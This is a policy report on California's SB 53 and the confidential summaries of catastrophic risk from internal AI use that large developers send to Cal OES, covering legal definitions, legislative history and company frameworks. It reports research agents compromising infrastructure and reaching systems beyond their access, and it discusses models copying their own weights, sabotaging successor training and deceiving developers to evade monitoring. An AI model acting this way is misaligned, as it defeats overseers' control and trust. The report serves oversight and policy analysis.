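# Confidential summaries of internal-use AI risk sent to California's Office of Emergency Services under SB 53

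## What is internal use of a frontier AI model, and what does SB 53 require about it?

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, is a state law on the safety of the most powerful AI models, which the governor signed on 29 September 2025. Most of it concerns documents that AI companies must publish, but section 22757.12(d) requires the largest companies to report privately to the state. They must send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set. The law doesn't name these documents, so this report calls them "internal-use summaries." They are exempt from the state's public records act, and within Cal OES, only staff with a specific need for them may read them.

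Cal OES coordinates California's response to wildfires, earthquakes and other emergencies. *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, a web page of the agency's California Cybersecurity Integration Center (Cal-CSIC), links to the Cal OES portal for SB 53 reports.

### Who owes a summary, and about what

SB 53 does not define "internal use". In the ordinary sense, it means a developer's use of its own model inside the company, whether or not the company has also released that model. Researchers define it more narrowly. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) uses "internal deployment" for systems that are available only within the organization that developed them and are already doing work there. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide to what companies should report, covers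 unreleased models and internal versions of released ones that have greater capabilities, wider access or weaker safety filters. Neither definition covers an engineer who uses exactly the product that customers use. But the duty in SB 53 applies to internal use of the company's "frontier models", which on the plainest reading includes released ones.

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. A foundation model is trained on a broad data set, produces general output and can adapt to a wide range of tasks. The count includes operations used in later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, so a model can start below the threshold and pass it later. Anyone who has trained a frontier model, or begun to, is a frontier developer. Only a large frontier developer,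 one whose revenue combined with its affiliates' exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year, must submit the internal-use summary. A well-funded laboratory with no products and no high-revenue affiliate would therefore not have to submit one, however capable its models, even though it uses them only internally.

Catastrophic risk has a narrow meaning here. It is a foreseeable and material risk that the way a developer builds, stores, uses or deploys a frontier model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing over $1 billion of property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

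- gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or acts without such oversight in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 excludes risks from lawful federal government activity and from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. It also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to that harm. Property damage can include damage to intangible property, but not a fall in the value of shares.

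### Why a model can be dangerous before its release

The definition covers a model's use as well as its deployment, and use alone can carry considerable risk, mainly because of the company systems an internal model can access. Kwon and Casper point out that an internal research system, unlike a chatbot the company sells, might run code on the company's servers and alter its production systems. It might also read the company's private code, launch training runs and call on other AI systems. Delaney and colleagues add that it might have access to the company's security controls, its safety tests and the model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model. A rogue employee or the model itself could put the model beyond its developer's control by copying the weights.

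Companies also run variants that they would not sell, such as "helpful-only" models, which lack the usual safeguards and comply with requests that the public version would refuse. Delaney and colleagues report that Anthropic kept helpful-only snapshots of Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws, and used one in a trial of how much it helped people with virology protocols. Such variants are useful for testing because refusals obscure what a model can do. Kwon and Casper also note that the users are employees in an environment the company controls, not anonymous strangers. However, a malicious employee would still get help that no customer could.

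A slower danger comes from using models to build their successors. A model or an employee could poison the next generation's training data or corrupt the code and tests, and Delaney and colleagues warn that such damage could compound over time and be hard to detect. Kwon and Casper describe internal deployment as "upstream" of public release because what a company does with its models today shapes its later products. It is doubtful how far SB 53 covers this danger. Sabotaged research might one day lead to a disaster above the statutory threshold, but the sabotage itself is gradual, and the law's definition of catastrophic risk requires a single incident. On the wording alone, a company could argue that much of this danger falls outside the definition.

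Few people can notice when something goes wrong with a model used only inside the company, because it draws no user complaints, independent tests, press coverage or attention from rivals. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its launch, according to Delaney and colleagues, and Anthropic used an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing the model on 7 April. The added risk of internal use comes from the model's own conduct and from people who already have access. Delaney and colleagues think outside hackers would probably find an internal model no easier to steal than a public one, and perhaps harder.

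OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a report of 6 September 2026, disclosed that agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) doing research inside the company had compromised its research infrastructure, getting into systems they were not supposed to control. On 20 July the company temporarily shut down the service on which it trained models, then restored it with significant new restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. On 7 August, preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities led it to move work on that model into more secure environments. OpenAI reports nothing on the scale of SB 53's thresholds, but it considered the agents' actions serious enough to interrupt training.

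### How much developers use their own models

Internal use has grown well beyond a few weeks of testing before a launch. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposed tracking how much of the company's research AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. Soni (2026) reported the first figures for Reuters in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Claude, Anthropic's family of models, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from 1% in March, and collaborated with people on more than 90% of it. Claude counts as leading a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. Anthropic said that Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the work.

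About 30,000 agents were active on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time that month. The company screens each action before an agent carries it out, and Soni reports that it blocked about one in 47,000, out of more than a billion decisions. That comes to over 21,000 blocked actions in the month. The rate doesn't measure how many of these were dangerous or how many harmful actions the screening missed.

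OpenAI's figures show a similar trend. The company reported that by mid-August agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of human labour in its research organization, and that the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices outside customers pay. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026) updated these figures on 18 November. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the median had reached $2,400 a day in October, and agents finished without help 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Some of that improvement may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. The rise in spending is consistent with Emberson's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

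*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents do well at monitoring training runs but have a 75% failure rate when writing complex inference code, the software that runs finished models. People at OpenAI still set research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or release a system.

Researchers also use models this way before the public has heard of them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a poll of 130 research employees in March 2026, the month before the company announced Mythos Preview. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the model as they would have without any AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower.

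Whether this activity speeds up AI progress is harder to establish. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had high-level access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic's improvement on clearly defined benchmark tasks was 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration, as The Rundown AI reports. The assessment was not a controlled experiment. Readers cannot retrace most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

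### The four flows of information

SB 53 creates four flows of information out of AI companies. They differ in what triggers them and who can read the information.

| Flow | Trigger | Recipient | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Being a large frontier developer; review at least yearly, with material changes published within 30 days | Anyone, on the company's website | Yes, with redactions |
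| Transparency report | Deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model | Anyone, on the company's website | Yes, with redactions |
| Incident report | Discovering a critical safety incident; due within 15 days | Cal OES | No |
| Internal-use summary | An assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use; due every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Cal OES | No |

A large frontier developer's framework describes its general approach to assessing and managing catastrophic risk, and the developer must follow it. The framework must cover internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The developer must summarize its catastrophic risk assessments of a particular model, and their results, in the transparency report.

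A developer must publish a transparency report only when it deploys a frontier model. SB 53 defines deploying as letting a third party use, modify or copy the model, or combine it with other software. A company's own staff are not a third party, so their use alone never triggers a report, however long they use the model and for whatever purpose. Giving the model to an outside party mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment either.

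For example, assuming Mythos Preview exceeded the computing threshold, Anthropic's researchers could work with it through March 2026 while the company had no duty to publish a transparency report about it. If Anthropic had only ever used the model internally, that duty would never have arisen.

An incident report can concern an internal model, and the reporting form must record whether it does. The bar is high, however. The California Legislature listed four kinds of critical safety incident:

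- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

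Only the deception clause can apply before anyone is harmed. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Without such an incident, the internal-use summary is the only one of the four documents in which a company must share risk assessment results for a model it has not deployed with anyone outside the company.

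## Why do these risk summaries go to the state in confidence?

The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required companies to publish their assessments of internal use on their websites. Amendments made on 5 September, 24 days before the governor signed the bill, replaced this requirement with a confidential summary to Cal OES. The change went against much of the expert advice that lawmakers had based the bill on, and the Legislature justified it in one sentence.

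### How publication became a confidential summary

Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. SB 1047 would have given the public redacted copies of companies' safety records and let the state's Attorney General request the full versions. After the veto, Newsom convened a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. The group published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, in June 2025, and Wiener drew on it for SB 53.

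*SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 16 July, describes the bill as it stood at the time and amendments that Wiener had accepted. The duty to report on internal use then differed from the final one in almost every respect.

| | Bill in July 2025 | Law as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Revenue above $100 million | Revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates |
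| Document | Any assessment of catastrophic risk or dangerous capabilities from internal use | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use |
| Reader | Anyone, on the company's website | Cal OES |
| Timing | A schedule, in days, that the company publishes in its safety protocol | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the company gives Cal OES in writing |
| Sensitive details | The company may redact them, but must describe and justify the redactions | The whole summary is confidential |
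| Source of the harm | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |

The July bill let companies redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A company had to keep the unredacted version for five years but did not have to show it to the state. Cal OES could therefore now receive details that the July bill would have let a company redact. The company decides whether to include them, since it has to provide only a summary.

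The definition of catastrophic risk also became narrower. In July, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) had complained that listing a single incident alongside a "scheme, or course of conduct" was contradictory and vastly expanded the bill. The final text keeps only the single incident. Gradual sabotage of a company's AI research would have fitted the July wording more easily.

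Wiener had also agreed in July to count a model's first crossing of one of its developer's own danger thresholds as a critical safety incident, which the company would have had to report to the Attorney General within 15 days. The enacted law has no such clause, so if an unreleased model crosses a threshold without causing an incident, the state may learn of it only from the internal-use summary.

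In July the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that the most serious risks might emerge well before deployment, and that publishing the summaries would help decision-makers, experts and the public prepare for them. Its second *SB 53* analysis (2025), written for a hearing on 11 September, repeats the point about early risks but omits the point about helping the public prepare. It lists the move to confidential summaries among a dozen changes made "to address opposition concerns", but does not identify who asked for it. Lawmakers also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The higher figure had applied only to repeated, knowing violations that created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe.

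Despite these concessions, the main business groups still opposed the bill unless the Legislature amended it further. The new text had gone into print only late the previous week, which left little time for debate, so the committee warned that some advocates might not have updated their positions.

### What the working group advised

The working group did not endorse any bill, but it generally favoured public disclosure. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, it argued that disclosures should go to whoever can best use them. Citizens, journalists, academics and civil society groups are often the first to spot harms from technology, especially when governments have limited resources, so policy "should often prioritize public-facing transparency". The group accepted that disclosure to a narrower audience, such as a government agency or certified auditor, might sometimes be appropriate,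 depending on the policy's purpose.

It also argued that oversight should cover companies' internal work, as it does in biosecurity, where rules govern internal research whether or not anyone releases the results. It gave clear priority to transparency about how developers protect unreleased model weights, including from their own staff. It noted that outsiders could not tell whether leading companies used basic measures such as access controls and insider threat detection.

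Opponents of the bill nonetheless cited the working group in their support. In a joint September letter that the committee reprinted, CalChamber and two technology trade groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and TechNet, argued that the working group "warns against this level of disclosure." They quoted two sentences from its report. In the first, the group wrote that companies can make general details about risks public without undermining security. In the second, it advised taking care with specific details of concrete vulnerabilities and notifying those who can fix them before wider disclosure.

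The quotation is accurate, but it does not support the objection. The passage is about what to tell the public, whereas by September the letter's writers were objecting to a confidential filing. They also left out the next sentence, where the group wrote that "security through obscurity" would not work for AI and that coordinated disclosure of flaws could make systems and users safer. Coordinated disclosure means first telling the people who can repair a flaw, then telling everyone else later.

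*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* says that companies could give the government sensitive commercial information at little risk if the government could assure them of good information security. The business groups doubted that California could meet this condition, and their argument is much stronger on this point.

### The case for confidentiality

A confidential store of risk reports is a target for attackers. CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet warned that cybercriminals, foreign adversaries and other bad actors might get into it, and that without "ironclad safeguards" the reporting requirement could make people less safe. One break-in at Cal OES could expose weaknesses at several leading AI companies. The groups offered no evidence that the agency's security was poor. A company can limit the damage by leaving technical details out of its summary, but details that make the summary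 useful to the state would also help an attacker.

They also called quarterly reporting unnecessary. Each filing adds to what a thief could steal, so the complaint is fair if nothing has changed since the last report. But internal use has been changing. The share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads grew from almost nothing to about a quarter in five months, and a yearly report could have missed the whole increase. The law also lets a company propose a different reasonable schedule.

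Publishing the summaries would be more dangerous than a breach at Cal OES. In its July letter, the CalChamber coalition compared publishing a detailed account of how a company guards its model weights to a bank posting online its camera positions, its guards' protocols and the times when it empties the vault. The coalition was writing about the general safety protocol, but the comparison suits an assessment of internal use better, because such an assessment might record which harmful actions the company's monitoring had failed to catch in tests. A malicious employee could exploit those gaps more easily than an outsider, who would first have to gain access.

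Redaction might not solve the problem. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, argued in July that even describing what a company had redacted, and why, could expose its business strategy or vulnerabilities. The association was objecting to the public transparency reports, which cover deployed models. The concern is greater for an unreleased model, because competitors could learn from even a heavily redacted assessment that the model exists and roughly what it can do.

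Companies might also write more frankly for a few officials than for rivals and the press. This is an inference, and confidentiality could instead make the summaries vaguer, since a vague summary is less likely to embarrass a company if nobody outside the government will see it.

California's constitution requires lawmakers to explain why they are limiting public access to official records. In Section 6 of SB 53, the Legislature found that incident reports, employees' reports and internal-use assessments "may contain information that could threaten public safety" if released, or that could hamper the handling of an incident. The July version of this finding did not mention internal-use assessments, which companies were then going to publish. Lawmakers later added the assessments to the finding, which they had originally written for other documents.

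The law's reasons for confidentiality only partly fit these summaries. Publicity could hamper the response to an ongoing emergency, but a routine assessment usually won't describe one. The danger to public safety is a better reason, since an assessment could reveal a flaw that the company has not yet fixed. Still, the legislature found only that these documents may contain dangerous information. That is a reason to withhold such information where it appears, but it doesn't show that every part of every summary is dangerous.

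Anthropic supported the bill and mentioned the confidential summaries in its letter. It argued that SB 53 would formalize what it and many other frontier companies already did, and that without such a law, competition could lead them to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. This is a good argument for making disclosure compulsory, but it gives no reason to prefer confidential disclosure to publication. The examples Anthropic gave of its existing practices, its safety policy and its models' system cards, are public.

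### The case for publication

Publication would let many more people examine the assessments. The Assembly's floor analysis, *SB 53* (2025), cites an estimate that Cal OES's ongoing work under the law might cost in the low millions of dollars a year, depending on staffing. That would pay for a small team, which must also review incident reports and produce an annual report on them. Academics and safety staff at rival companies could check published assessments at no cost to the state, and some of them know far more about frontier models than an emergency agency is likely to.

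If the summaries were public, outsiders could also compare what a company wrote about its internal risks with what it said elsewhere. The working group cited the tobacco and oil industries as warnings. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming with considerable accuracy while the company publicly described climate projections as uncertain. The group added that it was not attributing the same motives to AI companies. SB 53 improves on those cases because the state at least receives a summary. But only officials with access to that summary can notice if a company that sounds confident in public sounds worried there.

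Another argument is that confidential summaries do less to make companies compete on safety. The working group expected public and verified risk assessments to start a "race to the top", because a company with weak practices would stand out and attract scrutiny. Customers, investors and prospective employees never see the confidential summaries, so they can't use them to tell a company with poor controls on internal use from one with excellent controls.

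Assessments published under the July bill might also have been hard to compare. The bill set no common standard for them, and the committee had itself complained that model cards, the documents companies release with their models, vary so much in detail that some models can falsely appear safer than others. Assessments of internal use could easily have had the same fault. The working group's argument also depended on verification, and the Legislature removed the audits in the same set of amendments. Redactions could have left little to compare, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment suggest.

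Readers would still have learned from a thin public document that an assessment existed, when the company published it, how much it had withheld, and on what grounds. The California Legislature recognized the value of such information in SB 53's opening findings, where it declared that public trust would "significantly benefit" from access to information as companies research the effects of their own technology, and that sharing information with the public was a key way to increase transparency.

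### Does security require withholding everything?

The security argument is convincing for some of what an assessment might contain. A company should not publish the rules it uses to detect suspicious employees, the blind spots in its monitoring or instructions that would help someone build a weapon. But an attacker would probably gain little from learning the date of an assessment, the broad types of risk it covered, whether outside experts took part or whether the company judged the risk acceptable.

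The California Legislature requires large frontier developers to publish the other documents but lets them redact sensitive information. A developer's public framework must cover internal use and how it protects unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders, and its transparency reports concern models that anyone may be able to attack once they are released. An assessment of an unreleased model may need heavier redaction, because the model may have greater capabilities and weaker safeguards, and its users include the insiders the company is guarding against. But that does not explain why redaction would be unworkable only for these summaries.

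Companies have also chosen to publish information of this kind, such as OpenAI's account of how its agents compromised its research infrastructure and Anthropic's figures on blocked agent actions. Neither company seems to have thought that all public discussion of internal risk would help attackers.

The need for secrecy can also end when a company fixes a flaw or releases the model it assessed. Commercial secrets may last longer, particularly if the company never releases the model, but the Legislature justified confidentiality on grounds of public safety and incident response, without mentioning commercial interests. SB 53 sets no date when a summary stops being confidential, and it doesn't require Cal OES to publish a count of the summaries it receives, although from 2027 the agency must report annually on critical safety incidents in anonymized and aggregated form. Because the law covers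 so few companies, describing their summaries without identifying them might be difficult, but publishing a count would not endanger anyone.

Security concerns support redacting the summaries and publishing them later, and some researchers propose dividing reports into public and confidential parts. The risk of a breach also favors publication, since a thief gains nothing by stealing what a company has already published. SB 53 does not forbid a company from publishing whatever parts of its own summary it considers safe.

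## When must a company send a summary?

By default, companies must send a summary every three months, but it is less clear whether a company that has not assessed the risks of internal use must send one. SB 53 does not directly require companies to assess these risks, so the answer depends largely on what each company has promised in its own frontier AI framework.

### "Any assessment"

Section 22757.12(d) requires a company to send "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use". "Any" probably means both "every" and "if there is one". On that reading, a company that makes four assessments in a quarter must cover all four, and one that makes none has nothing to summarize.

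The word also makes this duty broader than the matching duty for transparency reports, which covers only assessments that a company conducts under its frontier AI framework. Section 22757.12(d) has no such limit, so on its plain wording, a company must send the state a summary even if it assessed an internal model under a voluntary policy or because its board wanted to know the risks.

SB 53 does not define "assessment". A formal risk report that executives approve is clearly one, but a single test result or a worried message from a researcher is harder to classify. A company would have good reason to leave such things out, since a summary of every message about risk would be useless. It would have a much weaker case for avoiding the duty by calling its assessments "reviews". Section 5 of the act requires courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes, so a judge would probably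 treat those reviews as assessments.

A company might also argue, though weakly, that an analysis which found no catastrophic risk is not an "assessment of catastrophic risk". The Legislature told Cal OES to set up a way of submitting summaries of assessments of "the potential for catastrophic risk", and Cal OES uses the same words on its portal page. A company can assess that potential and conclude that there is little or none.

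### "Resulting from internal use"

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers the development, storage, use and deployment of a model, but the duty to send a summary mentions only internal use. A company could arguably leave out an assessment of whether thieves could copy model weights from its servers, because that is about storage, whereas an assessment of whether a model doing research for the company could copy its own weights is about use. Training is harder to classify, because a model that learns by carrying out tasks on real systems is both under development and, in a sense, in use. Most assessments will probably cover more than one of these activities, and the law doesn't stop a company from reporting on all of them.

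The duty continues after a company releases the model. The law includes released models that do safety-critical work inside the company. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) likewise counts a model as internally deployed if it does privileged work such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can use it too.

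### Who sets the schedule?

SB 53 does not specify when the three-month period starts. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, so a company counting in calendar quarters would have sent its first summary by the end of March. Another company might count from its first assessment, or from the day it became a large frontier developer. Because that status depends on revenue in the preceding calendar year, a company whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2026 does not have to send a summary before January 2027.

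It is also unclear whether a company must file a summary for a quarter in which it made no new assessment. The law firm O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025) describes a duty to report "on a recurring basis", and Cal OES calls the documents "periodic summaries". Both descriptions suggest a filing every quarter. Delaney and colleagues recommend one even when little has changed, though it could largely repeat the last. They also recommend at least a brief report on any model above the computing threshold, even one no riskier than the company's public models. But their guide deliberately goes beyond the legal minimum. On a narrow reading of the law, a company with no new assessment could lawfully file nothing, and Cal OES could not tell whether the company had made no assessment or had missed its deadline.

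A company that does not want to report every three months can choose its own schedule. It must tell Cal OES the schedule in writing, but the Legislature gave the agency no express power to approve, reject or change it. The Legislature did expressly allow Cal OES to adopt regulations on which federal rules can substitute for the state's incident-reporting rules.

The law still requires the schedule to be "reasonable", even if Cal OES cannot enforce that limit. If a company announced that it would report once every three years, Cal OES could object and alert the Attorney General, who could sue the company for failing to transmit a required document. A judge would then decide whether the schedule was reasonable, and the penalty could reach $1 million per violation. This reading is an inference from the law's general enforcement clause, which does not mention schedules.

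The three-month default is the best guide to what is reasonable. A company that preferred six months could fairly argue that difficult tests need more time, but this is a weaker reason to delay the summary, because the company can summarize the assessments it has finished and report the rest later. Anthropic's experience supports allowing more time for tests. In a history of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) says that it finished one round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline and that the extra time improved the work. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing, which can fail to bring out a model's full abilities.

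A company could also tie its schedule to events such as the first internal use of a new model, which is closer to what researchers recommend. The word "schedule" does not clearly rule this out.

The sentence ends with a requirement for "written updates, as appropriate", but it is unclear what the company must update. The phrase follows the words about communicating the schedule, so it more naturally means that a company must tell Cal OES when its schedule changes. It could also refer to the summaries, and a company would then sometimes have to write to the state between filings because a risk had changed. Even on that reading, the company would be the first to judge when an update was appropriate.

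The public may be more likely to see a company's schedule for sending summaries than the summaries themselves. SB 53 exempts "a report of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use" from the public records act, but a letter that gives only filing dates may not count as one. If no other exemption covers the letter, a journalist could request it from Cal OES and learn how often the company had committed to report.

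A developer can comply with section 22757.13, which covers incident reporting, by following federal rules that Cal OES has designated. That option does not extend to the internal-use summary, which section 22757.12 requires. The summary duty would not apply if federal law preempted it, or to the extent that it strictly conflicted with the terms of a developer's contract with a federal agency.

### Can a company avoid the duty by assessing nothing?

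Section 22757.12(d) alone would not require a company to assess catastrophic risk from internal use. Charnock and colleagues write that SB 53 requires developers to assess this risk, and Delaney and colleagues write that developers must produce risk reports on it. Both are roughly right about the result, but the law reaches it indirectly, which leaves companies more freedom than either description implies.

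A company must follow its frontier AI framework, which must describe how it "approaches" ten subjects. One of these, in section 22757.12(a)(10), is assessing and managing catastrophic risk from internal use. Another, in (a)(4), is reviewing assessments and the adequacy of safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". If a company's framework says it will assess each new model before its staff may use it, the company must do so, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty if it does not. Once the company has made the assessment, it must send Cal OES a summary.

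A company could not safely write that it never assesses internal use. That seems hard to read as an approach to assessing the risk, and a court interpreting the law liberally would probably reject it. But a company could write that it assesses internal use "where appropriate", and then rarely judge an assessment appropriate. The state can hold a company to the plan it describes, but Delaney and colleagues note that the law sets no minimum standard for that plan.

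Paragraph (a)(2) gives some protection against an empty promise by requiring the framework to cover the thresholds a company uses to judge whether a frontier model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. This applies to frontier models in general, including those that never leave the company. The state could also argue that deciding an internal model is too weak to need a full assessment is itself an assessment, because it involves some judgment about the model's risks. A company could reply that a quick screening to decide whether to assess a model is not an assessment.

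Companies and their critics have already disagreed about what a framework commits a company to do. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of launching a model with high cybersecurity risk without following its own safety commitments, which SB 53 had made binding a few weeks earlier. Because OpenAI had released the model, outsiders could compare the launch with the published framework. If OpenAI had only used the model internally, the Midas Project might never have known it existed.

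The law may even discourage firm promises, since a company that commits to more assessments has more summaries to write and more commitments to break. The evidence is mixed. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which compares AI companies' safety practices, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. But the institute also judged that the frameworks had "weak teeth", because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority over decisions. A fuller framework can still leave it unclear when the company must assess a model.

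### When is internal use "extensive"?

SB 53 does not define "extensively". Kwon and Casper call this a critical ambiguity, because the word could refer to how long staff use a model, how much they use it, how closely they connect it to other systems or how much they rely on its output. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, has the same gap.

Kwon and Casper also describe extensive use as the threshold that triggers regulatory obligations. This overstates its importance, because the law mentions extensive use only in (a)(4), the provision on reviewing assessments before a decision. The requirement to describe how the company assesses internal use and the duty to send summaries are not limited to extensive use. If a company assessed the catastrophic risk of ten researchers trying out a new frontier model, it would owe a summary.

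The word matters because (a)(4) is the only provision that ties a review of internal use to a particular moment. Without it, a company could comply by assessing a model long after its staff had come to depend on it. But Kwon and Casper point out that a model can pass gradually from experiments into everyday work, with no single event that anyone would call deployment. A company might give the model to one team, then another, then connect it to the training systems, without ever deciding to "use it extensively" as the law assumes.

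A company running 30,000 agents at once, as Anthropic did in August, is using AI extensively in any ordinary sense of the word. Anthropic also wrote, in a passage that Charnock and colleagues quote, that Mythos Preview was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". It would be hard to argue that wide use is not extensive use. But the passage does not show when wide use began, which a regulator would need to know.

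Each company could remove much of the uncertainty by defining the word in its own framework, for example by the number of employees with access or by whether the model can change training code. SB 53 doesn't require companies to do this, or to explain when changes to an internal model call for a new assessment. Under (a)(6), a framework must describe how the company decides that a model has changed enough to require a new disclosure, but that provision refers only to the public transparency reports.

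### What have the companies promised?

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's official framework under SB 53 and also summarizes how OpenAI follows the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI applies the framework's assessment process to models it has deployed externally. "In some cases," it also assesses internally deployed models for the risk that they will circumvent oversight, but the framework does not specify which cases.

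This is narrower than the law, which in (a)(10) requires companies to cover catastrophic risk from internal use, "including" the risk that a model circumvents oversight. An employee who used an unrestricted model to help design a biological weapon would create a catastrophic risk from internal use even if the model evaded no oversight. The security part of OpenAI's framework describes safeguards against insiders, such as staff screening and monitoring for unusual activity, but these don't commit OpenAI to assessing what an insider could do with the model. The Attorney General could argue that the framework is incomplete. OpenAI could reply that the law requires only a description of its approach, and that it has given one.

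Other passages in the document are relevant to internal models, but none sets a deadline for assessing a model that only employees use. OpenAI runs evaluations "before deployment", which could include some internal launches because the document refers to both internal and external deployment. OpenAI may approve a model for continued development and internal use if the remaining risk is acceptable, and it records its reasons for accepting that risk. That record would be an assessment in any ordinary sense. OpenAI also runs lighter evaluations when it has reason to think a model's risks have materially changed.

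Because SB 53 covers "any" assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, a company must send a summary even if its own framework didn't require the assessment. For example, in August OpenAI moved development of its Astra model into more secure environments because of the model's possible cyber capabilities. OpenAI's framework might not have required an assessment of Astra's internal use, since a cyberattack doesn't necessarily involve a model circumventing its developer's oversight. But if OpenAI did assess whether that use could lead to a catastrophic cyberattack, it owed Cal OES a summary.

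Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic announced that its Frontier Compliance Framework would serve as its framework under the law, while its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. According to the announcement, the compliance framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI; and loss of control. The last two are particularly relevant to internal use, but the announcement does not mention internal use or the summaries to Cal OES.

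The voluntary policy has more specific triggers. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months. The report must cover any internal model that Anthropic has determined could pose significantly greater risks than the models in an earlier report. Only two kinds of risk count: misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model with extensive access might sabotage important work, and the automation of research. Any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research qualifies automatically. If Anthropic determines that a model poses significantly greater risks of these kinds than any model it has publicly analysed, it must also publish a separate analysis within 30 days.

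Anthropic's policy includes chemical and biological weapons among the triggers for publicly released models, but not among those for internal models. If a new internal model were much better at helping to make a biological weapon but no more dangerous in other ways, the policy would not require a separate analysis until the model's release. This may be sensible, since far fewer people can use an internal model. But SB 53 counts expert-level help with such weapons as a catastrophic risk, so a company that used similar triggers to decide when to assess internal use would miss part of what the law covers.

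Anthropic says its voluntary policy uses "catastrophic risk" in the ordinary sense, for dangers such as existential threats, and leaves SB 53's definition to separate compliance documents. But an assessment under the voluntary policy could also cover a risk that meets the statutory definition, and the company would then have to send the state a summary of that assessment. Anthropic can also easily change the voluntary triggers. It published five versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and in the fourth it revised its approach to the separate analyses of individual models.

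Other large developers have made less specific commitments. Delaney and colleagues report that version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework describes possible safeguards for "high-stakes internal deployments" in which a model might well undermine human control. The company would have to judge the risk before applying those safeguards, but that is not a promise to assess every model before internal use. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI among twelve developers whose policies cover accountability and future updates. Such provisions help identify who is responsible for a framework, but they do not oblige the company to assess a model before its engineers start working with it.

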